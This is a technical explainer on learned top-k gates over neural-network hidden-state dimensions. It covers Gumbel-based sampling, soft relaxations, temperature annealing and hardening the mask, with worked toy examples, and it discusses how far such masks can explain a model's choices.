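# Learned top-k gates on hidden-state dimensions: how they work and whether they explain a model's choices

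## What is a top-k gate on a hidden state, and what is it meant to show?

A top-k gate is a small trainable component of a neural network that keeps k of the numbers in a vector and sets the rest to zero. Engineers use such gates to shrink vectors and speed up search. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use them to narrow down what a network's choice depends on. If the network makes the same choice from 20 numbers as from 2,000, those 20 seem like a good place to look.

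A search engine might use a neural network to choose which of three documents to rank first for a query. For each document, the network processes the query and document together and produces a hidden state, which is a vector h of d numbers at one layer and one position in the text. In current language models, d runs into the thousands. A scorer f then turns each hidden state into a score, and the document with the highest score ranks first. The same scheme covers a model that picks an answer to a multiple-choice question, or a router that picks which of several language models should handle a request.

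A dimension is one coordinate of h, the hidden state that passes between layers. A direction is any weighted combination of coordinates, such as "twice dimension 1 minus dimension 4". A neuron, strictly speaking, is one unit inside a feed-forward layer, after that layer's nonlinear function, so it is not a dimension of the hidden state. However, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses "neuron" for a single dimension of any hidden vector.

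The gate rates the dimensions and produces a mask m, a vector of exactly k ones and d − k zeros. The score becomes

s = f(m * h),

where * multiplies entry by entry. Whatever sits in a dimension with a zero in the mask never reaches the scorer.

### A scorer with five dimensions

Let d = 5 and k = 2, and let f be linear, so it multiplies each dimension by a weight and adds the results. The table gives the weights, the hidden states for three documents, and each dimension's share of document A's lead over document B.

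| Dimension | Weight | A | B | C | Share of A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Score | | 19 | 12 | 10 | 7 |

A wins by 7. Because f is linear, this lead is the sum of each dimension's weight times the difference between A's value and B's value. Dimension 1 contributes four of the seven points. Dimension 3 has the largest value in every hidden state but contributes nothing, because A and B have the same value there.

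The mask (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) keeps only dimensions 1 and 4. With it applied, the scores drop to 5, −1 and −2, and A still has the highest score, 6 above the second-highest.

Many real search systems use the same arithmetic. They compute one vector for the query and one for each document, called embeddings, and score a document by multiplying the two entry by entry and summing, so the query's vector serves as the weights. In *Learning to Select*, Wu, Zhang and Nie (2026) rate dimension j for a given query as e_j(p_j − n_j), where e is the query's embedding, p is a weighted average over documents that people marked as relevant, and n is an average over irrelevant documents that nonetheless score high. This is the last column of the table, with averages in place of A and B. They then train a one-layer network to predict these ratings from the query alone and keep the k dimensions with the highest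 predictions.

With five dimensions and k = 2, there are only ten possible masks, so you can try them all, but with d = 4,096 and k = 32 there are roughly 10^80. The gate therefore has to learn its mask by gradient descent. Training uses random noise and starts with a soft mask that hardens over time.

### Whose choice, and which inputs?

Gates differ in two ways that change what a mask can tell anyone.

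A fixed gate keeps the same dimensions for every input, so a person can study one short list and check it against thousands of inputs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SMEC*, train a fixed gate for text and image search, with one learned number per embedding dimension. They use it for compression and don't claim that it explains anything. An input-dependent gate computes a new mask for each input, as the one-layer network of Wu and colleagues does for each query. This comes closer to what most people mean by an explanation, which is an account of what a particular choice was based on.

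An input-dependent gate can also usually keep fewer dimensions than a static one. *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (Lyu, Roy and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of selection on document ranking. Fewer than ten features came close to the best ranking when the selection could vary from document to document, while a static selection needed about 30% of the features. These were ready-made input features of documents, not hidden dimensions, but the trade-off should carry over. The smaller number somewhat overstates the input-dependent gate's advantage, because ten features per document may add up to a great many across a collection. The gate also computes the mask from the input, so the pattern of ones can itself pass information to the scorer.

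Gates also differ in when they are added. A built-in gate is trained together with the scorer, so the model makes its choice using the masked score. Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2024) build classifiers of this kind on raw inputs in *InterpretCC*. They want to tell a user that a prediction was made "because and only because" the input fell into certain named categories. They argue that explanations fitted after training can only approximate what the model did.

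When the gate is applied to a hidden state, that guarantee covers only the last step, scoring. The scorer depends only on the kept dimensions, but earlier layers computed each of those dimensions from the whole query and the whole document.

An after-the-fact gate explains an existing model, which stays frozen. One way to fit such a gate is L2X, from *Learning to Explain* by Chen, Song and colleagues (2018). It jointly trains a selector network, which picks k input features, and a second network, which tries to reproduce the frozen model's output from those features alone. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that this amounts to training a surrogate for the original model. A good L2X mask therefore shows that k features are enough for another network to predict the model's choice, but not that the model itself used them. In the framework of *Explainability as statistical inference*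 (2022), L2X maximises a lower bound on a likelihood in which the frozen model supplies the target labels. Much the same training with true labels produces a built-in gate, so the two kinds of gate are mathematically similar.

The alternative is to skip the surrogate and feed the masked vector back into the frozen model. This tests the right model, but on vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Zero is also an arbitrary stand-in for "no information". In the toy scorer, for example, zeroing dimension 3 lowers document A's score by eight points. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces masked values with a learned baseline vector.

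Some systems have features of both kinds. Wu and colleagues freeze the network that computes the embeddings, but their system ranks with the masked query.

### Three things that look like a learned gate

The simplest similar method keeps the k largest activations and needs no training. In the toy scorer, this rule keeps dimensions 2 and 3 for every document, so the scores become 12, 13 and 11 and document B wins. An activation's size measures how much of a feature the hidden state holds, but the choice depends on how much the candidates differ in that feature.

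Wu and colleagues ran this comparison on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with papers to match to them, using an encoder with 1,024 dimensions. They measured NDCG@10, a ranking score from 0 to 1. Using all dimensions scored 0.702. Keeping only the dimensions with the largest query activations scored 0.706 at its best setting, and the learned gate scored 0.839 with 30% of the dimensions. Part of the gap between those two methods comes from the gate's training on relevance labels, which the activation rule did not use. A linear adapter that trained on labels and used every dimension scored 0.774, which is probably the fairer comparison.

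An L1 penalty is more similar to a top-k gate. It adds the sum of the absolute weights to the training loss, which drives many weights to exactly zero. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) uses sparse weights in the last layer of a deep network, so that a person need only inspect the few features with non-zero coefficients. For a linear scorer, dropping dimension 3 with a fixed mask gives the same scores as setting its weight to zero. However, a top-k gate keeps a preset number of dimensions, whereas the number left by an L1 penalty depends on the penalty's strength. And when f has several layers, each dimension is multiplied by many weights, all of which must reach zero before the dimension drops out. Lyu and colleagues describe one method, LassoNet, that handles this by adding one extra weight per feature to limit the size of that feature's other weights.

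Attribution scores are the third case. Methods such as LIME and SHAP give each feature a number for how much it contributed to an output the model has already produced. The last column of the toy table is an attribution score. The model still took every feature as input, and De Cao and colleagues stress that a low score doesn't guarantee that the model ignored the feature. A hard mask does guarantee that the scorer after it ignores the masked features.

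Scores that rate features one at a time can also miss features that matter only in combination. Chen and colleagues built a test case in which the label depends on the product of two inputs, neither of which is informative alone. A gate can in principle find the pair because it is trained on the loss from the whole set of features it selects.

### From pixels and genes to hidden states

The first learned gates acted on raw inputs. During training, L2X multiplied the input by a relaxed mask. To explain a given case, it then kept the k features with the largest learned weights. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) dropped the fixed k, so it could keep three features for one input and eight for another.

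In *Concrete Autoencoders for Differentiable Feature Selection and Reconstruction*, Abid, Balin and Zou (2019) instead learned one fixed set of features for a whole dataset, for example 20 of the 784 pixels in images of handwritten digits, from which a second network reconstructed the full image. Their main motive was to save money on measuring gene expression, since a laboratory that knows which genes to measure can skip the rest. Standard compression methods such as principal component analysis don't help with this, because each component mixes all the genes. A direction in a hidden state is like such a component, because reading it can require every dimension.

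De Cao and colleagues' 2020 method masked input words and, in a variant, whole hidden states at chosen word positions. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) masked single units in an LSTM, an older type of language model. Its mask marks units to overwrite, the reverse of a gate that marks units to keep. Overwriting about five of 1,300 hidden units was enough to switch the model's preference between a singular and a plural verb in 89% of cases.

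In the newest related work, *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026) learn masks over the hidden dimensions of two Qwen3 language models, whose hidden states have 2,560 and 4,096 dimensions. They copy the selected dimensions from one input's hidden state into another's, then check whether the answer changes accordingly (from "city" to "country", say) while answers to unrelated questions stay the same. They use an L1 penalty on the mask instead of a fixed k. Learned sets of directions did better on this test than masks over dimensions, which suggests that individual dimensions may not be the best unit to select.

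None of these studies combines a top-k gate, the hidden dimensions of a language model, a choice among options to explain, and a check on what the kept dimensions mean. The evidence on such gates therefore has to come from related studies, whose results about pixels or LSTM units may not transfer.

### Four claims in one hope

The hope that a mask shows what a choice rests on bundles together four claims.

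1. Few dimensions suffice. The scorer chooses as well from k dimensions as from all d.
2. They are the ones needed. Other sets of k dimensions would have done worse.
3. They cause the choice. Change their values in the model under study, and the choice changes.
4. A person can say what they mean, and the description holds up on new inputs.

Good accuracy with few dimensions shows only that those dimensions are sufficient. In the toy scorer, dimensions 1 and 5 give document A the same lead of 6 as dimensions 1 and 4, so two training runs could settle on different masks and suggest different explanations of the same choice. Dimensions 4 and 5 also rank A first, without the dimension that contributed most. Overall, nine of the ten possible pairs rank A first.

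After-the-fact gates can also mislead because a model may still use a feature that can be removed without changing its output. De Cao and colleagues illustrated this in 2020 with a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest input that preserves the model's answer ends with a single 8, but the model must have counted both digits to solve the task almost perfectly.

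Showing causation requires an intervention. Probes, which are classifiers that predict some property from a hidden state, measure only correlation, as De Cao and colleagues noted when they turned to overwriting units. An after-the-fact gate with a surrogate also measures only correlation. A built-in gate rules out any direct influence from the dropped dimensions, but some kept dimensions may not matter, because a scorer forced to keep exactly k may give them almost no weight.

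When a gate selects raw inputs, it is easy to tell what each one represents, because a gene has a name and a pixel has a place in the image. A dimension of a hidden state has only a number, such as 1,874, and it may help store many unrelated features at once. Even a label that sounds right may be wrong, because an explanation can seem plausible to people without being faithful to the model.

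## How can a network learn which k dimensions to keep?

A top-k gate gives each dimension a score, called its gate logit, and keeps the k dimensions with the largest logits. The logits are trainable parameters if the gate is fixed, or the output of a small network if the gate depends on the input. In both cases the logits have to be learned, but a hard top-k rule blocks the usual way of training them.

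### Why a hard mask has no useful gradient

Networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, the training program computes how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a little way in the direction that lowers the loss.

A gate over five dimensions with logits (2, 1, 0, 0, −1) and k = 2 has the mask (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Raising the third logit from 0 to 0.5 changes neither the mask nor the loss. Once it passes 1, dimension 3 abruptly replaces dimension 2. The derivative of the loss with respect to the third logit is therefore zero everywhere except at 1, where it doesn't exist. *Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with two numbers and k = 1. Because the gradient is zero, gradient descent leaves the logits where they started, even if keeping dimension 3 would halve the loss.

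One way around this is to let the logits set the probability of each mask. The average loss is then

L(φ) = Σ P(m | φ) · loss(m),

where φ is the vector of gate logits and the sum runs over all masks m with exactly k ones. For a given scorer each loss(m) is a fixed number, but the probabilities change smoothly with the logits, so L has a gradient. Dinh, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Reservoir of Importance*, use the fact that this average can never fall below the loss of the best single mask. Training therefore pushes down an upper bound on the best loss, and the two meet when all the probability sits on the best mask.

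For a hidden state of realistic size, this sum has far too many terms to add up. A program can only sample a few masks, so it needs a way to send a gradient back through a random draw. The standard method moves all the randomness into noise that doesn't depend on the logits and smooths the step that turns noisy logits into a mask.

### Drawing k dimensions with Gumbel noise

The Gumbel-max trick takes care of the randomness. For each dimension i, draw a number U_i uniformly between 0 and 1, turn it into Gumbel noise, and add the noise to the logit:

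κ_i = φ_i − log(−log U_i).

The gate then picks the dimension with the largest noisy logit κ_i. It picks dimension i with probability w_i / W, where w_i = e^φ_i and W is the sum of all the w's. These probabilities are the softmax of the original logits φ_i.

You can see why by treating each dimension as an alarm clock that rings after a random time. The waiting time −log U_i is exponentially distributed with an average of 1. Rearranging the formula above gives e^(−κ_i) = (−log U_i) / w_i, which is the waiting time of a clock that runs w_i times as fast. The clock with the largest κ_i therefore rings first, and each clock's probability of ringing first is its share of the total speed. In the example, the speeds are 7.39, 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, so the five dimensions come first with probabilities 0.59, 0.22, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.03.

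To draw k dimensions, take the k largest noisy logits. Clocks of this kind have no memory, so after the first one rings, the others carry on as if the race had just begun. Second place goes to one of the remaining clocks, again in proportion to speed. This is sampling without replacement, and Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, prove that the dimensions i₁, i₂, …, iₖ come out in that order with probability

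P(i₁, …, iₖ) = w(i₁)/W × w(i₂)/(W − w(i₁)) × … × w(iₖ)/(W − w(i₁) − … − w(iₖ₋₁)).

This is the Plackett–Luce distribution. In the example, dimension 1 followed by dimension 2 has probability 0.592 × 0.218/0.408 = 0.317. The reverse order has probability 0.218 × 0.592/0.782 = 0.165. A mask doesn't record the order, so the pair {1, 2} has probability 0.48. The next most likely pairs are {1, 3} and {1, 4}, at 0.17 each.

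For k = 32, the same sum would run over about 10^35 orderings. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2021) point out in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* that training never needs to compute this sum. It only needs samples, and drawing one takes d random numbers and a sort.

Gate logits don't measure how often the gate keeps each dimension. Dimension 1 comes first 2.7 times as often as dimension 2, but the gate keeps dimension 1 in 88% of draws and dimension 2 in 58%, which is only 1.5 times as often. Kool and colleagues warn that in the extreme case, where k equals the number of options, every option is in the sample with probability 1, whatever its logit.

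Here is one draw in full.

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate logit φ | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Uniform number U | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gumbel noise | 0.37 | −0.48 | 1.03 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Noisy logit κ | 2.37 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 0.09 | −0.33 |
| Hard mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On this draw, the noise moves dimension 3 above dimension 2, so the scorer receives a pair that the logits alone would not have selected. If the pair works well, training should raise the logit for dimension 3.

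### One logit per dimension

With only d logits, the gate can't represent every distribution over masks. For example, it can't make the pairs {1, 4} and {2, 5} likely while keeping mixed pairs such as {1, 5} unlikely. A separate logit for each mask would allow this, but no computer could store that many. The restriction applies only to the random masks used during training. Any single mask is still reachable, because the k largest logits can belong to any k dimensions. However, dimensions that help only in combination may be harder to find.

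Dinh and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how using fewer logits affects accuracy. They prune language models by keeping two of every four consecutive weights, so their gate selects weights and not hidden dimensions. Their method uses four logits per group of weights, while an earlier method, MaskLLM, uses six, one for each possible pair. On a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over seven question-answering and reasoning benchmarks was 64.5% with four logits and 64.4% with six. When they kept two of every eight weights, their method used eight logits per group and MaskLLM used 28, and accuracy was again about the same.

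Dinh and colleagues suggest why the smaller set of logits might even be easier to train. When a sampled mask does well, the update raises the logits of the weights in it, which also makes every other mask containing those weights more likely. With a separate logit for each mask, the network has to learn about each one more or less from scratch. The same argument should apply to hidden dimensions, as long as a dimension that helps in one set usually helps in others.

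### From a sample to a soft mask

The noise no longer blocks the gradient, because κ_i rises one for one with φ_i for any value of U_i. But picking the k largest κ's is still discontinuous. *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations* (Xie and Ermon, 2019) replaces this step with a smooth approximation, called a relaxation.

For k = 1 the relaxation is the Gumbel-softmax. It replaces "one for the largest, zero for the rest" with

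g_i = e^(κ_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(κ_j/τ),

where τ is the temperature. When τ is small, nearly all the weight goes to the largest κ. When τ is large, the weight spreads evenly.

For larger k, a program could pick the top k exactly by taking the largest number, setting it to minus infinity, and repeating with what remains. The relaxation replaces each pick with a softmax, then adds log(1 − g_i) to every κ_i. If g_i is 1, this sets κ_i to minus infinity, so the dimension can't be picked again. A g_i of 0 leaves κ_i unchanged, and values in between lower it by a finite amount. The soft mask is the sum of the k softmaxes, so its entries always add up to k.

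```
input: gate logits φ[1..d], number to keep k, temperature τ

for each dimension i:
    u = random number between 0 and 1
    a[i] = φ[i] − log(−log u)

m = (0, 0, ..., 0)
repeat k times:
    g = softmax(a / τ)
    m = m + g
    a = a + log(1 − g)

return m
```

Programs also keep 1 − g from rounding to zero, since log 0 would make the gradient unusable. The method runs k softmaxes over d numbers, one after another, which takes little compute compared with running a language model.

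The noise draw from the table gives these soft masks:

| Dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 10 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| τ = 1 | 1.04 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| τ = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At τ = 10 the mask multiplies every dimension by roughly k/d = 0.4. At τ = 0.1 it nearly matches the hard mask (1, 0, 1, 0, 0).

The middle row has an entry above 1, which no real mask would have. The first softmax gives dimension 1 a weight of 0.63, so the algorithm adds log(0.37) = −0.99 to its noisy logit, which drops from 2.37 to 1.38. That is still the largest of the five, and the second softmax gives dimension 1 another 0.42. At this temperature, the algorithm partly picks the same dimension twice. The problem disappears as τ falls, because a first weight very close to 1 leaves the dimension with almost no weight in the second softmax.

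Every logit now has a gradient. The program differentiates the loss through the scorer, the soft mask and the k softmaxes back to φ, treating the noise as fixed. This gradient is exact if the scorer receives soft masks, but biased if it will eventually receive hard ones. Some methods therefore use the straight-through estimator, which runs the scorer on a hard mask during training and uses the soft mask only to compute gradients.

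### Independent selectors and independent gates

There are two simpler designs, and neither guarantees k different dimensions.

One method uses k separate selectors, each of which picks one dimension by Gumbel-softmax. People call these concrete selectors because the Gumbel-softmax is also known as the concrete distribution. L2X, the method of Chen and colleagues, draws all k picks from the same set of logits, so it can pick the same dimension more than once. With the example's logits, two independent picks would land on the same dimension 41% of the time, and 35% of the time both would land on dimension 1.

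The concrete autoencoder of Abid and colleagues gives each selector its own logits, k × d in total, so selectors can specialise in different dimensions, but two can still settle on the same one. *Agentic AI Reasoning and Learned Sampling for Task-Aware Projection Selection* (Elhadidy, D'Souza and Arzani, 2026) addresses this problem in using such selectors to choose X-ray angles for a CT scanner. At the end of selection, the method takes each selector's most probable angle, removes duplicates, and fills the empty places with the most probable unused angles. The final set has the right size, but no selector ranked the added angles first. The method scores these angles differently for its two prediction targets because a different rule worked best for each.

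The other design gives each dimension its own yes/no gate, independent of the rest. The Gumbel-sigmoid gate is the two-option version of the Gumbel-softmax:

m_i = sigmoid((φ_i + log U_i − log(1 − U_i)) / τ).

This value lies strictly between 0 and 1. The hard-concrete gate, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2018, stretches it to a slightly wider interval, such as −0.1 to 1.1, and then clips anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The gate can therefore drop a dimension completely on some draws during training and still have a gradient on the draws that aren't clipped.

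With independent gates, k is only the average number of dimensions kept. Suppose each of the five dimensions had its own gate, which opened as often as the top-2 gate keeps that dimension (88%, 58%, 23%, 23% and 9% of the time). Two gates would open on average, but exactly two would open in only 45% of draws.

The usual way to control the number of open gates is to add a penalty to the loss for each gate that is likely to be open. The right size of penalty is hard to find. Li and colleagues tried this method on the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early language model. (Attention heads move information between positions in the text.) Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of heads from 30 to 11, but at other settings a larger penalty sometimes left more heads. They never kept more than 117 heads, however small the penalty. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information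 for Dynamic Feature Selection* also reports having to tune a penalty for a similar method, which then did about as well as concrete selectors on images of handwritten digits.

Some designs let the number vary. *Elastic Attention* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a yes/no gate for each attention head to decide, depending on the input, whether the head reads the whole text or only part of it. Training nudges the fraction of heads that read only part towards a loose target of 70% for question answering and 100% for tasks such as summarising. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, one version of the system ended up at about 64% and 73% respectively. A varying number is fine for saving computation, but a fixed k makes masks easier to compare when a gate is meant to explain a choice. Any difference in performance then comes from which dimensions the gate keeps, not how many.

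### Two quantities called temperature

The word "temperature" covers two different settings in this literature. One is τ, the softness of the mask. The other is the scale of the noise relative to the logits, which Dinh and colleagues call λ. They set it by dividing the logits by λ before adding the noise:

κ_i = φ_i / λ + Gumbel noise.

Increasing λ shrinks the differences between logits, so the outcome depends more on the noise and less on the logits. A chatbot's temperature setting plays the same role as λ, since it controls how random the output is and has nothing to do with soft masks.

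Changing τ doesn't affect which dimensions have the largest noisy logits, because dividing all the κ's by the same number doesn't change their order. If λ stays at 1 while τ goes to zero, each mask becomes hard, but the example gate still draws the pair {1, 2} with a probability of only 0.48, so the mask the scorer receives keeps changing between steps. Reducing λ makes the choice more consistent, raising the pair's probability from 0.27 at λ = 2 to 0.77 at λ = 0.5 and 0.96 at λ = 0.25.

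By contrast, a gate with a high τ and a low λ produces almost the same blurred mask at every step, so the scorer receives some input from every dimension and the gate never selects an actual subset.

The two settings aren't fully independent in Dinh and colleagues' version. Dividing the logits by a smaller λ widens the gaps between the noisy logits, which sharpens the softmaxes, so lowering λ also hardens the mask.

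### How fast to cool

Most methods begin with soft, noisy masks and end with nearly hard, nearly fixed ones. Engineers call this annealing, after the slow cooling of metal. Dinh and colleagues use the schedule

τ_t = max{ τ_end, τ_start × (τ_end / τ_start)^(t/T) },

where t is the training step and T is the number of steps over which the cooling runs. The temperature falls by the same percentage at every step until it reaches τ_end, and then stays there. They use the same formula for λ. Over the first 1,500 of 2,000 steps, τ falls from 1 to 0.05 and λ falls from 1 to 0.002. The gate logits start out almost equal, with a spread of about 0.01, so early masks are close to uniformly random.

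They compared exponential cooling with linear cooling, which subtracts the same amount at every step, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The pruned model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 21.3 with exponential cooling and 27.0 with linear cooling. Its average accuracy was 55.0% with exponential cooling and 53.5% with linear. Exponential cooling also gave lower perplexity at the two other final noise levels they tried, by about five points each time. Varying the final noise level between 0.001 and 0.003 changed perplexity by only about one point.

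The formulas suggest why. Halfway through the cooling, λ is 0.045 under the exponential schedule and 0.5 under the linear one. With 150 steps of cooling left, it is 0.004 under the exponential schedule and 0.1 under the linear one. Linear cooling keeps the masks noisy for most of training and then cuts the noise fifty-fold in the last tenth, which leaves little time for the logits to adjust. But the comparison changed τ and λ together, so we can't tell from it which one needs to fall early.

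If the temperature falls too slowly, or not at all, the gate never settles on a fixed selection. Abid and colleagues found that each selector keeps passing on a blend of features when the temperature stays high. Li and colleagues tracked which attention heads their gate selected during training and found that the set never stopped changing without annealing. With annealing and k = 12, the set stopped changing after about 14,000 steps, and the rest of training only adjusted the model to those 12 heads.

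The method has no separate noise scale, so lowering τ can't have directly stopped the set of heads from changing. Presumably the logits grew far enough apart during training that the noise could no longer reorder them. The choice of k also mattered. When the gate kept 108 of the 144 heads, 92% of the set had stopped changing after 17,000 steps, but some heads were still swapping in and out at the end of training. This may be because the heads near the cut-off were about equally useful. A gate on hidden dimensions could well behave the same way, in which case the last few dimensions in the mask would depend on when training stopped.

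If the temperature falls too fast, the gate settles on a set of dimensions before it has learned which ones are useful. Abid and colleagues report that a selector with a constantly low temperature can't explore different combinations and gets stuck in a poor solution. Suppose dimension 4 in the example would be valuable, and training raises its logit by 0.1. With the noise draw from the table, its entry in the soft mask rises by 0.015 at τ = 1, but by only about 0.0001 at τ = 0.1. At the lower temperature the loss barely changes, so the gradient is close to zero, and it stays small until a noise draw puts dimension 4 near the cut-off. Meanwhile, the scorer adapts to the dimensions that the gate already favours, which makes them seem more useful than they would with a scorer trained on an even mix.

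There is no standard starting temperature. Li and colleagues began at 1,000 for BERT but at 0.1 for a translation model, and finished at 10^−8 for both. Whether a temperature is high depends on the scale of the logits, which in turn depends on the learning rate and the length of training. *Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) avoids setting the length of the cooling by hand. It trains concrete selectors through a sequence of temperatures, moving to the next one when the loss on held-out data stops improving. This requires more checking during training but makes premature cooling less likely.

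### Soft masks without noise

A gate can also learn without noise, because a smooth function of the bare logits has a gradient. Elhadidy and colleagues compared gates with and without noise on their CT problem, in which a network predicts how hard blood rubs against the wall of an aneurysm from X-rays taken at a few of 180 possible angles. They trained on 200 simulated cases and tested on 20. Their noise-free gate passes each logit through a sigmoid, keeps the K largest values, and uses a straight-through estimator for the gradient.

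When the network had to predict friction at every point on the wall from a single angle, the relative error was 0.062 with the noise-free gate and 0.166 with the Gumbel selector. A fixed angle gave 0.193, so the Gumbel version had learned very little. Duplicate selections can't explain this, since there was only one selector. With 15 angles, the two methods were about equal, at 0.041 and 0.042. For a simpler target, the average friction, the Gumbel method did slightly better with two angles and slightly worse with one.

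This doesn't show that noise itself does harm, because the two methods also used hard masks differently. Both chose their angles during the first 500 of 3,000 passes through the training data, then trained the network on the final hard mask. During those first 500 passes, the noise-free method also ran the network on a hard mask at every step and gave that part of the loss fifty times the weight of the soft part, while the Gumbel version used only soft masks. The study also included a search without gradients, in which an AI agent running Claude Opus 5.0 proposed sets of angles, trained the network on each, and revised its proposals. With one angle, it reached an error of 0.059 after an average of about eight trials per search. With thousands of hidden dimensions to choose from, eight trials would test a much smaller share of the possible choices.

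More principled noise-free operators ensure that the soft mask adds up to k. Xie and colleagues treat selection as a shipping problem. Each of d numbers is a parcel that must go to one of two warehouses, "keep" or "drop", and the first has room for exactly k. The cheapest plan sends the right k parcels to "keep". An extra term that rewards spreading parcels across both warehouses makes the plan change smoothly with the numbers. The error relative to the hard selection is at most proportional to the strength of that term divided by the gap between the kth and (k+1)th largest numbers. The method requires an iterative calculation at each training step, and the bound is weakest when those two numbers are nearly tied, which is when the choice between them is most in doubt.

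*LapSum* (Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues, 2025) avoids the iterations. It gives each dimension the mask value F((φ_i − b)/τ), where F is the cumulative distribution function of Laplace noise, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It chooses the threshold b so that the values add up to k. Because F is made of exponentials, the equation for b has an exact solution once the logits are sorted, so the whole operation takes about as long as a sort. With the example's logits and τ = 1, b is 0.77 and the mask is (0.85, 0.60, 0.23, 0.23, 0.08). No entry exceeds 1, and the values are close to how often the Gumbel gate keeps each dimension (0.88, 0.58, 0.23, 0.23 and 0.09). In effect, LapSum gives the scorer something like the average of many random masks, whereas the Gumbel gate gives it one mask at a time. This makes training steadier, but the scorer is never trained on a particular pair of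 dimensions alone.

*Fast LapSum* (Antczak, Książek and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster version that processes 100 million numbers in 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.2 seconds for the original. A hidden state with a few thousand dimensions hardly needs that speed, but the paper's comparison with DFTopK is more relevant here. DFTopK places the threshold halfway between the kth and (k+1)th largest logits. It is also fast, but its mask doesn't add up to exactly k, and only those two logits affect the threshold. In LapSum every logit affects the threshold, so raising one dimension's value always lowers the others a little, and dimensions far from the cut-off still receive some signal.

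Antczak and colleagues also caution that a mask that sums to k need not have exactly k non-zero entries. At any temperature above zero, all d entries of a LapSum mask are positive, as are those of the successive softmaxes. In the example, the three dimensions outside the top two hold 0.54 of the mask's total of 2. A scorer trained on such a mask can learn to use these extra dimensions.

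## How does the soft mask become a hard one, and what changes?

Once training ends, the gate no longer needs noise or a temperature. It keeps the k dimensions with the largest learned logits and sets the rest to zero, so the example logits (2, 1, 0, 0, −1) now give the same mask every time. The program can store a fixed gate's mask as a list of k positions, but an input-dependent gate has to rank its logits again for each input.

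The dimensions with the k largest logits are also the most likely draw during training, but they may not be drawn together very often. At full noise, the example gate drew dimensions 1 and 2 together 48% of the time, so a scorer trained that way received other pairs for more than half of its training.

A hard mask also doesn't show how close the choice was. At k = 3, dimensions 3 and 4 tie for last place, and the program keeps whichever one its sorting routine puts first. Exact ties are rare in a trained gate, but near-ties probably aren't. Anyone who treats a mask as an explanation should therefore also look at the logits just above and below the cut-off.

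In *Generative Diffusion Models of Stochastic Graph Signals*, Uslu, Hadou and colleagues (2026) remove the gate's noise well before training ends. Their network generates signals on a graph, such as the future returns of 468 stocks, and its gate keeps half of the remaining graph nodes at each of three stages. The gate adds Gumbel noise to the nodes' learned scores before ranking them, and the noise scale falls from 1 to 0 over the first three-quarters of training. In the last quarter, the gate selects nodes as it will at inference, so the rest of the network can adapt to that selection. The exact schedule mattered little, as long as the gate explored broadly at first and became deterministic well before the end.

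### What the scorer receives in place of the full vector

The simplest option is to set dropped dimensions to zero. The main alternative is to replace each one with its average over the training data. For a linear scorer, both options give the same ranking, because the averages shift every score by the same amount. For example, the average of dimension 3 over the toy scorer's three documents is 7.67, and filling it in adds 7.67 to every score. For a nonlinear scorer the choice can matter, because zero may lie far outside a dimension's usual range. A scorer trained with a built-in gate adapts to the zeros, but a frozen scorer can't, so the average, or a learned baseline like that of De Cao and colleagues, is safer for a gate added after training.

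Hardening the mask also changes the scale of the scorer's input. Early in training, a soft mask multiplies every dimension by about k/d, whereas a hard mask multiplies k of them by 1 and the rest by 0. A scorer that is still learning can adjust its weights to compensate.

In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) keep the model's weights frozen and adjust the scale through the mask instead. Their method removes attention heads and feed-forward neurons from language models. A removed component has a mask value of 0, but a kept one can have any positive value, such as 0.6 or 1.3. After training, they delete the components whose mask value is 0 and multiply the other mask values into the model's weights. In the toy scorer, a mask value of 1.5 on dimension 1 would turn its weight of 2 into a weight of 3, and the scorer would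 still receive only k numbers.

Many networks have a normalisation layer between the hidden state and the scorer. One common type, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the square root of its average squared entry. If this layer comes after the mask, it magnifies the kept dimensions. Suppose all 4,096 entries of a hidden state are about the same size and the gate keeps 32 of them. The divisor then shrinks by a factor of √128, so the kept values are about 11 times larger than they would be without the mask.

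Some options are magnified more than others, which can change their order. If the toy gate keeps dimensions 2 and 3, documents A, B and C score 12, 13 and 11. With RMSNorm after the mask, the scores become 3.00, 3.08 and 3.05, and A drops from second place to last.

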